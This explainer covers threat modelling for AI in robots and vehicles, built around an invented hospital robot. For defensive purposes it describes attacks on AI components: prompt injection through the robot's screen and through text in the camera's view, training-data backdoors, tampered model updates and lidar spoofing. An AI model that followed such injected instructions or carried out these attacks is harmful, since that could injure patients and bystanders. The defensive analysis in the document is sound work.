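# Deriving risk controls for AI in robots and vehicles from asset inventories and threat, consequence and vulnerability tables

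## What the method is and where it comes from

Robots and vehicles increasingly rely on AI models to see, plan and steer. One way to decide which protections those models need is to start with a list of the machine's AI assets: its models, datasets, sensor streams and anything else whose loss or corruption could hurt someone. For each asset, the team writes down what could threaten it, which weakness would let the threat succeed and what harm would follow. The team records these in a threat, consequence and vulnerability (TCV) table, where each row ends with a control.

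Take a hospital delivery robot. It is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. It weighs 100 kg loaded and drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, along corridors that it shares with patients. A camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) look ahead. A person detector picks out people in the camera images, a language model turns requests from staff into a list of tasks, and a fleet server sends new versions of the models to every robot. One row of its table might read:

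| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | An intruder on the fleet server swaps the detector for an altered version that misses people | The robot installs whatever the server sends, without checking who made it | The robot does not slow for a patient and hits them at up to 1.5 m/s, which could break a frail person's hip | The robot checks each model for the maker's digital signature and refuses any model without one |

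In 2015 hackers exploited the kind of weakness described in that row to take remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* that the car lacked code signing, so a chip inside it would accept new programming and pass instructions to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

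### What the column headings mean

Several professions have defined the terms used as the table's column headings, and their definitions differ. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines an asset as a "person, structure, facility, information, material, or process that has value", but adds that the department's national infrastructure plan does not count people as assets. Excluding people would be a mistake for a robot, since the analysis is done to protect the patient in the corridor. An asset is better understood as anything the analysis is meant to protect, such as the patient, or anything whose compromise could cause harm, such as the person detector.

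ISO 31073, the international standard for risk-management vocabulary, is the closest thing to a common source for most of the other terms. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, took eight terms from it for an ontology, a machine-readable model of how concepts relate. In their ontology, a risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and threats and hazards are both risk sources.

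Sources differ on how a threat differs from a hazard. According to DHS, a threat is directed at something and a hazard is not. Yet its lexicon also counts natural occurrences as threats and gives cyber attacks as the example of an "intentional hazard". O'Reilly's *Terminology*, a page from a risk-assessment handbook, treats the two words as analogous. The most workable convention follows the two professions' usage. A threat is a possible cause of harm to or through an asset, and security engineers normally mean a deliberate act. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm without anyone intending it.

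Suppose the robot's maker trained the person detector on very few pictures of people in wheelchairs, and the detector misses a patient in a wheelchair. The injury is the same as in the row above, but there was no attack. A safety engineer would record this as a hazard. A security engineer who starts by asking who would want to cause the injury might never add the row, and a safety engineer might never think of the intruder.

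The distinction also affects how long a control keeps working. DHS calls risks from people adaptive because people change their behaviour in response to protective measures. An intruder locked out of the hospital's fleet server may try a technician's laptop next, whereas the gap in the training pictures stays the same until someone fills it.

Vulnerability has two meanings that are easy to mix up in a table. In the ontology, it is a property of a system or component that makes it susceptible to a risk source, such as the robot's missing signature check. The US Coast Guard instead defined it as "the conditional probability of success given that a threat scenario occurs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007). The vulnerability column lists the property, which an engineer can repair, and the estimated probability belongs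 with the scores.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains the probability with the levees of New Orleans. During Hurricane Katrina, water rose over some levees because the surge was higher than they were designed for. Others collapsed at lower water levels because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had expected. A person detector can also fail in both ways. It may meet conditions outside its operating domain (the places, speeds, lighting and so on that its makers designed it for), or it may fail well inside that domain because of an undiscovered flaw.

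In the ontology, a consequence is the direct outcome of a risk that affects objectives. Golpayegani and colleagues add a separate term, impact, for what that outcome does to people, society and the environment, because ISO's risk documents describe risk from the organisation's perspective, while the EU's AI Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. Their definitions of risk differ in the same way. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

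They treat the robot's failure to stop as the consequence and the broken hip as the impact. A TCV table has one column for both, and the entry must include the injury. The maker may care about an entry such as "detector accuracy degraded", but the hospital can't judge from it how badly someone could be hurt. So a consequence here means the harm that follows if the threat succeeds, measured on a stated scale.

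A risk control makes a threat rarer, a vulnerability harder to exploit or a consequence less severe. A course on building design from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, teaches that designers can reduce only vulnerability, because arresting terrorists is a job for the police. A robot maker can also reduce the consequences, for example by lowering the robot's top speed, which makes a collision less severe whatever caused it.

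Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. In the example row, a thief could still steal the maker's signing key, or the maker could unknowingly sign a faulty model. DHS gives "unmitigated risk" as a synonym and illustrates it with a risk that the assessment never considered, which would therefore be missing from the table.

### How the columns came together

Threat, vulnerability and consequence became a standard set in American work on terrorism and infrastructure in the 2000s, though Carl Roper's 1999 manual for security professionals had already defined threat, vulnerability and risk. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 told a new department to combine assessments of threat and vulnerability, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, pointed out that neither the Act nor the related strategies defined the terms. In three consecutive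 paragraphs, the 9/11 Commission wanted grants to follow "risks and vulnerabilities", then "threats and vulnerabilities", then only "vulnerabilities".

The Research Service then compared methods from electric power, ports, and oil and gas, and found much the same sequence in most of them. Analysts identify the critical assets, describe the threats, assess how vulnerable each asset is to specific threats, and work out the risk. Finally, they identify and rank ways to reduce the risk. A robot team fills in its table in nearly this order.

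The Coast Guard's version was already close to a threat, consequence and vulnerability (TCV) table. Its experts paired 12 modes of attack with 50 potential targets to make 600 scenarios, and judged which were credible. Each credible scenario received one of five threat levels. The analysts scored vulnerability on four questions, such as how easily an attacker could reach the target, and rated the damage in six categories, ranging from death and injury to symbolic effect.

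Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, gave the words exact meanings in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005):

- Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period.
- Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it happens.
- Consequence is the expected size of the damage, given that the attack succeeds.

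Defined this way, threat, vulnerability and consequence multiply into an expected loss. Pursuing the attackers reduces the threat, hardening the target reduces vulnerability, and preparing to respond reduces the consequences. RAND describes threats by type of attack rather than by group of attackers, reasoning that people who allocate protection need to know what is under threat more than who threatens it and why. The robot's row likewise specifies what the intruder does, but not who the intruder is.

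The Department of Homeland Security reached the same formula in stages in its grant programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) describes. Up to fiscal year 2003, officials equated risk with population. In 2004 and 2005 they added threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from 2006 they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. Grant money was at stake. In 2004 Wyoming received about $28.34 per resident from the main state grant, and New York received $4.10.

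A year after the change, the department was in effect setting vulnerability, one of the three terms, to 1 because it had trouble telling how vulnerability differed between states or cities. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2007 that the model treated most of the country as equally vulnerable. This shortcut would defeat the purpose of the method for a robot, because a vulnerability column with the same entry in every row wouldn't show an engineer what to fix.

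The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a West Point review of more than 60 articles and reports, found competing definitions of terrorism risk but a literature that still centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Because the framework comes from terrorism analysis, it is biased towards deliberate attacks. A threat in RAND's sense requires both intent and capability, which excludes hazards such as a gap in a set of training pictures. A team that uses the framework for AI has to choose to include such hazards.

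Information security has also long started from assets, sorting them by what an attacker could compromise. The University of York's *Cobots Threat Modelling*, guidance on robots that work alongside people, uses the traditional headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the hospital robot, these would mean that camera footage stays private, that the robot behaves as its makers intended, and that it works when the ward needs it. In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (2024), Sheh, Geappen and Harriss also identify what needs protection before asking whom it needs protection from and what the damage might be.

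*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives a reason to keep that order for AI in particular. Attackers can manipulate a model with techniques designed for models or reach it through ordinary software and hardware flaws. Defenders cannot work out how a flaw would affect the AI until they know which components an attacker would want to influence.

No standard appears to use the method's full name. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), published at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a similar framework that selects security controls in light of AI-specific threats and builds on existing US government standards. Engineers also have established analyses for malfunctions (HARA), attacks (TARA) and unsafe control actions (STPA). Teams assemble the asset-and-table method from parts like these, so two companies may well mean different things by the same name.

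### From sensor to wheel

Before a team can list a robot's assets, it needs to understand how the robot works. Neupane and colleagues describe a common design with three layers: perception, planning and navigation, and control. Perception uses raw sensor data to work out where things are, sometimes as an occupancy grid, a map that marks each patch of floor as free or blocked. Planning uses the map and a destination to produce waypoints, a series of positions to drive through. Control turns the waypoints into motor commands. Most modern designs also include faster reactions that connect sensing to movement with little planning.

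In the hospital robot, the camera and lidar handle sensing, and the person detector handles part of perception. When a nurse asks the robot to take samples to the laboratory, the language model breaks the request into tasks, and conventional software then finds a route and drives the wheels. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so the altered detector in the example row can cause the robot to injure a patient even if the route software and motors work correctly. Similarly, in 2020 researchers subtly altered a speed-limit sign, and Tesla cars sped up by 50 miles per hour because their camera system misread it. The fleet server is outside this chain, but its updates can change the models inside it.

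A component is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Most stages can use either kind. A route planner may use A*, a search procedure that looks for the shortest path through a map, or a neural network trained by trial and error, with rewards for good moves and penalties for bad ones. Motor control may use a fixed formula that keeps correcting the gap between the robot's actual and desired state, or a learned policy. In the hospital robot, the person detector and the language-model planner are learned, and the route and motor software is not. A planner can be autonomous without being learned, because one with entirely written rules still makes its own decisions from what the sensors report.

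Sheh and colleagues explain the difference with two versions of a machine that catches a ball. One observes the throw and uses the equations of motion to calculate where to stand. The other watches many throws and learns where balls tend to land. The learned version has the advantage of picking up the effects of wind and air resistance, which the equations may leave out. If both machines were moved to the Moon, an engineer could adapt the first by changing its value for gravity. The second has no such value, so it would have to learn to catch again, and nobody could tell whether some of its behaviour still depended on Earth's gravity.

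The hospital robot's maker is in the same position with the wheelchairs. No line of code in the person detector deals with them, because the detector's behaviour came from its training pictures. Those pictures therefore belong on the asset list next to the detector, with a note of where they came from and which versions of the model were trained on them.

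## Listing the AI assets of a robot

The team first has to decide what counts as part of the robot. For the hospital robot, the list could cover only the machine itself, or it could also include the fleet server, the office where engineers train the person detector, and the company that supplied the language model. Covering only the machine makes the list shorter, but it could leave out the assets that the intruder in the example row attacks, since that intruder never goes near the robot.

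A workable rule is to list everything that can change how the robot behaves, including anything run by another organization. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to pretrained models, which a company buys or downloads instead of training its own. They want the system diagram to show the data collection behind such a model, even if the supplier does it where the customer can't see it.

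*Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, which Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues wrote for the French research project PRISSMA (2021 to 2024), covers satellite positioning, roadside equipment, the traffic control centre and the developers' premises as well as the self-driving vehicle. It also describes the parts without AI, so that the team could later look for threats that reach the AI through those parts. Its list of 11 kinds of user, from passengers to workshop staff who plug into the vehicle and update its software, is a good start on working out who can change which parts of the system.

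The team also writes down the operating domain, because it affects what belongs on the list. Suppose the hospital robot works on a single floor. If the hospital later wants it to use the lifts, the lift controller becomes an asset, and so do any training pictures of people standing in lifts.

Next, the team follows the data from sensor to motor and notes every component that reads, changes or stores it. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues did much of this work for cars in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One of their tables breaks driving functions into 13 smaller tasks, and two more link those tasks to sensors, software modules and AI techniques. Collision avoidance involves seven of the tasks, so a team that listed it as a single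 item would hide most of what could go wrong. Dede and colleagues relied mainly on published research because carmakers disclose little about what is in their cars, but a robot maker can ask its own engineers.

This breakdown suits some designs better than others. Dede and colleagues describe a trend towards models that turn camera images directly into steering commands. With such a model, the team has one asset to list instead of several, and there is no intermediate output that another component could check.

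Some assets, such as the person detector's training images, never appear on the path from sensor to motor, so the team also has to look for assets across the model's life cycle. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) divides the life cycle into 12 phases, from defining the business goal to assessing the finished model's value. *Threat Modeling for AI* uses three: assembling the data, training the model and deploying it. Three phases are enough for a first list, as long as the team remembers that each model update repeats them.

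*Threat Modeling for AI* also shows why a one-word entry such as "camera" isn't enough. In its example, a camera collects training images and sends them to a central server. Someone could alter the scene in front of the lens, disable the camera or exploit a flaw in its software. They could also tamper with images in local storage or intercept them on the way to the server. If the hospital robot saves clips for training, those clips need their own entry.

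### What to record about each asset

A good record has seven fields:

- Function: what the asset does for the robot.
- Version: the exact release in use, or "unknown" if nobody can tell.
- Origin: where the data came from and, for a model, where its weights (the numbers it learned in training) came from.
- Owner: the person or team responsible for it.
- Who can change it: everyone with enough access to alter it, including suppliers and technicians.
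- What consumes its output: the components that would receive a wrong result.
- Fallback if lost: what the robot does without it.

The last three are the most useful later. People who can change an asset are candidates for the threat column. The consumers and the fallback help the team work out how a fault could lead to an injury.

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues add another useful field, which records whether an asset needs confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity. They list only integrity for sensor data, but the hospital robot's camera footage also needs confidentiality.

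### AI bills of materials

Software companies already keep machine-readable inventories. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, their versions and their suppliers. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and information about them.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements that the G7 countries agreed an AIBOM should contain. It had set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The elements fall into seven groups, covering the inventory document itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says the elements are voluntary and expects them to change as AI develops.

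The elements for AI supplement those for ordinary software, which American and partner agencies updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises starting with those general elements for any kind of software.

The G7 list has 13 elements for each model. The producer element can hold several names, because one company may train a model and another may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). The description covers the model's known weaknesses and its lineage, meaning the models it was derived from. Another element is a hash, a short code computed from the model file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a technician can check whether the model on a robot is the one in the record.

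Neither the model elements nor the system elements include who can change a component or what happens if it fails. A robot maker should record both.

An agreed format for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) doesn't ensure that publishers fill it in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They started with 2.9 million models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. Their tool, from the software-security organisation OWASP, collects what each publisher has posted and scores its completeness out of 100.

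Every AIBOM had all the required fields, but this means little because those fields mostly identify the model and give the file its structure. Limitations, safety risks and meaningful descriptions were often missing or thin. Some publishers may know more than they post, but a robot maker that downloads the model has only the published information that the tool had.

Tools that inventory ordinary software also leave gaps. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study in which generated SBOMs consistently listed fewer components than the reference data. A maker that trains its own models has a better option in AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues mention. This system writes and signs the inventory during training, while the datasets and settings are still available.

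### The hospital robot's inventory

The table below applies the procedure to the hospital robot. All its entries are illustrative. Patients and the corridor are also assets, but the table lists only the AI and the parts it depends on.

| No. | Asset, function and version | Origin | Owner; who else can change it | Feeds | Fallback if lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera stream: images of the corridor (firmware 3.2) | Camera supplier | Hardware team; supplier, hospital technicians | 3, 5 | Slow to 0.3 m/s and rely on lidar |
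| 2 | Lidar stream: distances to obstacles (firmware 1.8) | Lidar supplier | Hardware team; supplier, hospital technicians | 9 | Stop |
| 3 | Training pictures: examples for the detector (set 12) | Public datasets and saved camera clips, with labels from a contractor | Data team; labelling contractor | 5, 6 | Keep the current detector |
| 4 | Base vision model: starting point for the detector (release 2) | Public model-sharing site | Perception team; the model's publisher | 5 | Use the maker's stored copy |
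| 5 | Person detector: finds people in images (version 4.1) | Base vision model, fine-tuned on the training pictures | Perception team; fleet administrators | 6, 9 | Slow to 0.3 m/s and rely on lidar |
| 6 | Release tests: decide whether a new detector goes out (set 5) | Pictures held back from training | Safety team; perception team | 11 | Release nothing new |
| 7 | Language-model planner: turns requests into tasks (version 2.0) | Weights from an AI company | Software team; AI company, fleet administrators | 9 | Staff pick a destination on the screen |
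| 8 | Planner instructions: ward names and permitted tasks (version 31) | Robot maker and hospital | Hospital IT; software team, fleet administrators | 7 | Use the last saved copy |
| 9 | Route and motor software: steers and drives (version 7.4) | Maker's own code, not learned | Control team; fleet administrators | Motors | Brakes engage |
| 10 | Onboard computer: runs the models and the motor software (model B) | Computer supplier | Hardware team; hospital technicians | 5, 7, 9 | Brakes engage |
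| 11 | Fleet server: sends updates to every robot (build 218) | Maker's code on a cloud company's machines | Fleet administrators; cloud company | 5, 7, 8, 9 | Robots keep their current versions |

The last step is to draw the "Feeds" column as arrows, which show connections that are hard to see row by row. The fleet server has arrows to four other assets, including both learned models and the motor software, so whoever controls it controls nearly everything the robot does. The camera feeds both the current detector and the training pictures for the next one, so what happens in the corridor this month can affect how the robot behaves next year.

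The arrows also help in checking the fallbacks. If the person detector fails, the robot is supposed to slow down and rely on lidar. But the detector and the motor software that reads the lidar run on the same onboard computer. If that computer freezes, the robot loses both, and the brakes engage only if something outside the computer triggers them.

### From dependency links to attacks

*Threat Modeling for AI* bases a method on these links. It recognises eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose for the model and its training). For each asset, the team uses a scale of nine capabilities to record what an attacker could do. Four involve reading the asset, four involve changing it, and one is withholding it.

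An attacker may be able to change an asset in four ways: rewrite it at will, make limited changes, influence it indirectly, or contribute to it without seeing the rest. These categories are more precise than the usual "loss of integrity". An attacker's capabilities usually weaken from one linked asset to the next. For example, someone who can rewrite the hospital robot's training pictures can influence the person detector but can't set its weights directly.

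The team then compares its findings with a catalogue of attacks that lists the minimum an attacker needs for each one. A backdoor attack, for example, plants a pattern in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever the pattern appears. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the finished model's inputs. Because the hospital robot's camera clips go into its training pictures, a visitor who can put a pattern in front of the camera could in principle do both, though the pictures would still have to get past the people who label them. A team that had left out the arrow from the camera to the training pictures would probably miss this possibility.

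In this method, the team writes down what it assumes an attacker could already have done to each asset from a supplier, and why. Acceptable reasons include records of the asset's history, the supplier's reputation and wide use by others. The last two are weak reasons to trust an asset in a robot, because a popular vision model may be free of tampering and still be poor at detecting wheelchairs.

The method's main attraction is that when researchers publish a new attack, the team can check it against the existing record without analysing the robot again. Evidence that the method works is limited. *Threat Modeling for AI* applies it to a company's document-search system and to an AI agent that writes code in the Rust programming language. The analysis found that carefully worded prompts might get past the filter around the search system's language model. It also showed how an attacker could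 get the coding agent to install a malicious package with the same name as an internal one.

The method's designers worked both examples themselves and didn't compare the results with another method's. Neither system has a motor. The paper also mistakenly gives the same examples for validation criteria as for inputs, so teams will need to write their own criteria, such as the highest rate of missed people at which the maker will release a detector.

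### Which way of dividing assets to use

Each published scheme would miss something in the hospital robot's table. The eight asset types would cover the training pictures, the release tests and the planner's instructions, but not the onboard computer or the fleet server, which that analysis treats as places where an attacker could get at the AI. The mapping by Dede and colleagues would cover the sensors, the detector and the motor software, but its tables have no place for training data or suppliers.

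PRISSMA divides assets into data and functions. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues developed this scheme for a generic vehicle and used it to select the threats for which the project needed tests. Of its 18 functions, nine are marked as likely to use AI and one is the server that supplies AI updates, so a team using the scheme would have found the fleet server. More than half of the data assets are cryptographic keys, certificates and related records. That makes sense for cars that exchange messages with roadside equipment, but it is too much detail for a robot in a corridor.

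ENISA's 2020 taxonomy is now mainly of historical interest. Its six categories are data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. The actors include data scientists and cloud providers, which is useful because attackers can gain access through people. ENISA derived the categories from the phases of a model's life, without testing them on a particular system, and warned that asset mapping would take time to mature.

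von der Assen and colleagues built on ENISA's categories in ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of the work. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool then reads the assets off the drawing and looks up threats and controls for them.

This is the only one of the five that its designers tested on other people. Four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and found 44 threats. Seven people without security training then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats. One of those four was a pharmacist who had little understanding of AI and had struggled to identify the assets.

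That is encouraging, but the test was easier than a robot maker's job. The participants received a description of the platform, and the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already contained all 44 that the experts had identified. The test is therefore evidence that people can pick relevant threats from a good catalogue, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a missing asset. The participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average.

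In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft letters. The tool found ten assets in the drawing but displayed only four, because the firm had chosen confidentiality as its main concern. A hospital that made the same choice might never look at the assets that keep its robot from hitting people.

The best way to list a robot's AI assets is probably to combine two schemes. Dede and colleagues' breakdown by function covers the path from sensor to motor, and the eight asset types are a good checklist for the model's life cycle. Servers and computers still need to be examined separately.

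### Where inventories go wrong

Training data and suppliers are the easiest assets to leave out because neither is on the robot. PRISSMA's table of data assets has no entry for training data, although its description of the developers' premises mentions such data. In the hospital robot's inventory, the same omission would remove the row where someone might have noticed the lack of wheelchairs in the training data. Leaving out the labelling contractor would omit a company that can change what the detector learns.

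Entries can also be too broad to act on. One PRISSMA entry, "ITS software", covers the code of every element in the transport system, including the AI. That may be fine for a generic vehicle, but an engineer can't name one owner, one version or one fallback for all that code. If any of these fields needs two answers, the entry should probably be split. There is little point, though, in listing every layer of a neural network when the same people train, replace and test them all together.

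Shared parts, such as the onboard computer, are harder to spot because each team sees only its own use of them. Another example is a software library that crops and rotates pictures during training to give the detector more variety. *Threat Modeling for AI* points out that an attacker who compromised such a library could alter the pictures just before the model learns from them. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal this, because the stored pictures would be intact and engineers rarely keep the altered copies. If two models use the library, it belongs on the list once, with an arrow to each.

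Finally, an inventory can become outdated within a month. Suppose the fleet server installs version 4.2 of the person detector while the inventory still lists 4.1. An engineer who looks up the detector's training pictures will then get the wrong answer. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's elements include one date for the last change to the inventory and another for the last change to the system. If the system's date is later, the inventory may be out of date. A safer approach is for the fleet server to reject any update that arrives without a new inventory entry.

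## Finding threats and vulnerabilities for each asset

Once the inventory is complete, the team fills in the threat and vulnerability columns for each asset. People often mix up the two. A threat entry gives a source and an act, and a vulnerability entry gives the property that lets the act succeed.

The illustrative table below shows a poor attempt at both columns for the hospital robot's language-model planner, then a better one. Prompt injection, which the poor version mentions, means slipping instructions into text that a language model will process.

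| Version | Threat | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | The planner is vulnerable to prompt injection | Hackers could take over the robot |
| Better | A visitor types a request on the robot's screen that tells the planner to ignore its list of permitted tasks | The planner receives the request and the list as one piece of text, and the route software accepts any destination the planner sends |

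The poor version has a weakness in the threat column and an attacker in the vulnerability column. It is also too vague to act on, because an engineer can't tell from "hackers" whether to lock the screen, the network or the server room.

One way to sort out a muddled row is to imagine that everyone in the hospital is honest and careful, then put whatever would still be true in the vulnerability column. The planner would still receive everything as one text, and the route software would still accept any destination. The visitor's request works only if both weaknesses are present, so fixing either one would stop it. If either weakness were enough by itself, each would need its own row.

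Public records of software flaws often separate threats from vulnerabilities in the same way. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency team, describes a flaw in the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The threat's source is an attacker on a nearby network, and the act is sending the robot a program that it stores and later runs. The vulnerability is that the robot doesn't check who sent the message.

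The inventory records who can change each asset, so it already points to some possible threat sources, such as the labelling contractor and the cloud company. Anyone who walks down the corridor is also a possible source, because the camera captures whatever is in front of it.

### Working through catalogues

The quickest way to find threats is to start with published lists. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has a taxonomy that sorts such attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For road vehicles, the annex to UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity lists threats to back-end servers, communication channels and update procedures, among others, and suggests mitigations.

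For each asset, the team goes through the entries and either writes a row or notes why the entry doesn't apply. The ATLAS entry for crafting data that a model will misread applies to the person detector, because people in the corridor can change what the camera sees. False satellite-positioning signals don't apply, because the hospital robot has no satellite receiver. The team should write that reason down, since it would stop being true if the maker added a receiver, for example so that the robot could cross the car park.

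One catalogue is rarely enough. With the UN annex, the team would consider the fleet server and insiders who abuse their access to it, but would probably miss a printed pattern that hides a person from a learned detector. With ATLAS, the team would be more likely to find the printed pattern than the server and insider threats.

A catalogue entry such as "adversarial data" is also too general to use as a table row, because it could mean a sticker on a wall or an altered video feed, which need different controls. The team still has to work out who could carry out the attack on this robot, where, and which property of the robot would let them.

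### Questioning each connection

The second way to find threats is to ask the same set of questions about each arrow between assets. The best-known set is STRIDE, which came from Microsoft and is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The table applies it to the connection between the hospital's fleet server and a robot.

| Kind of threat | Question about the connection |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could another computer pose as the fleet server? |
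| Tampering | Could someone alter a model on its way to the robot? |
| Repudiation | Could an administrator send a bad update and later deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Could someone copy the person detector during the download? |
| Denial of service | Could someone block updates, so that a known flaw stays in place? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone who may edit only the planner's instructions also replace the motor software? |

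Some of these questions are about the computers at either end of the connection, not the connection itself. A common rule is to check data in transit for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and to check running software for all six types of threat.

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied STRIDE to a wheeled or tracked robot with a language-model planner. In their design, a nearby server collects sensor data, asks a language model in the cloud for a plan and sends commands to the robot. They drew one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot. A trust boundary is a line where designers can no longer assume that incoming data is safe. Data crosses these boundaries, or affects what crosses them, in six places:

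- between the operator and the server
- between the server and the cloud language model
- from a separate camera overlooking the area to the server
- between an outside information service and either the server or the language model
- between the server and the robot, by radio
- between the robot and its physical surroundings

At each crossing, they looked for three categories of threat. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and intercepted messages. Adversarial threats are inputs that cause a perception model to make mistakes, and conversational threats work through the language model's instructions. Each category had its own catalogue, and ATLAS was the one for adversarial threats.

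They found that several categories of threat often apply to the same crossing. On the radio link, for example, an attacker could intercept commands or alter sensor data to mislead the vision software. The link could also carry images of text that the language model would later treat as an instruction. A company whose network, vision and language specialists each review only their own part could easily miss how these threats combine.

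Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three attacks through to the robot's movement. In the first, an operator's crafted request leads the language model to produce an unsafe plan, and nothing checks the plan's safety before it reaches the robot. In the second, text in the camera's view becomes part of a written description of the scene, and the language model follows that text as an instruction. In the third, an outside service that the language model consults while planning returns false instructions, and the server has no record of the exchange.

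They also found that no component kept a log that an intruder couldn't alter. This left the system open to repudiation, because after an injury nobody could establish whether an operator, the language model or an intruder had caused the movement.

The analysis was done on paper, with no test on a physical robot, although each of the three attacks builds on published demonstrations. The missing safety check on plans is a feature of the design drawn for the analysis. Other teams can look for the same gap, but the analysis doesn't show how many real robots have it. The hospital robot's maker should find out whether its route and motor software enforces its own speed limit and list of permitted areas, whatever plan it receives.

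The hospital robot runs its planner on board, so it has no radio link to a cloud model for anyone to intercept. But its maker trains its own detector, so it also has to examine poisoned training data and the supply of models. Nagaraja and colleagues left these out because they assumed that an outside company controlled the language model. The maker needs to add the training pictures, the base vision model and the labelling contractor to its diagram and ask the same questions about them.

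### Where learned components are weak

Learned components have some weaknesses that ordinary software doesn't, and these arise at different stages of a model's life cycle. Nobody can list every input that a learned component will get wrong, so the table lists kinds of weakness instead.

The first stage is the data. A model picks up the gaps and mistakes in its training data. The hospital robot's training pictures show few wheelchairs, and its labelling contractor may have mislabelled some people. Visitors can also influence the pictures through the clips the robot's camera saves.

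During training, the model improves on whatever its engineers measure. Suppose that one in every 100 people in the training pictures uses a wheelchair. A detector that missed all of the wheelchair users could still find 99% of people. The release tests might not reveal this, because the inventory lists the same collection as the source of both the test and training pictures. The vulnerability is that the maker sets no separate pass mark for wheelchair users.

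The next weakness is in the supply of weights. An engineer can read suspicious code, but can't tell from a file of weights what the model will do in every situation. A model could therefore pass its tests and still contain a backdoor. Checking the file's signature wouldn't help if the backdoor was already there when the publisher released it.

*SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on robots that use foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It sorts risks into four layers: the model, the robot's own chain from perception to movement, the services and suppliers around it, and the effects on society. Each risk goes in the layer where it enters, even if the harm appears in another. For example, the paper places a poisoned model in the model layer and a compromised robot-software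 package in the supplier layer, though both could lead to the same dangerous movement. The same rule works well for the vulnerability column, because an engineer usually has to fix a problem where it enters.

Once the robot is in use, it is vulnerable through its input. An unusual shape or texture can disrupt the patterns that the person detector learned from its training images. An attacker can also make the sensor itself produce false data, which the software then processes correctly.

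Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested spoofing attacks on a lidar mounted on the roof of a moving car. Earlier experiments of this kind had reached no more than 5 km/h. On a private road, the car approached a pedestrian beside the lane at up to 60 km/h while a roadside device aimed laser pulses at the lidar from as far as 110 metres away. The pulses hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it travels before it reacts.

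The team also attacked a lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting to help it recognise its own laser pulses. At 60 km/h, a modified attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances above 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The second figure is hard to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack.

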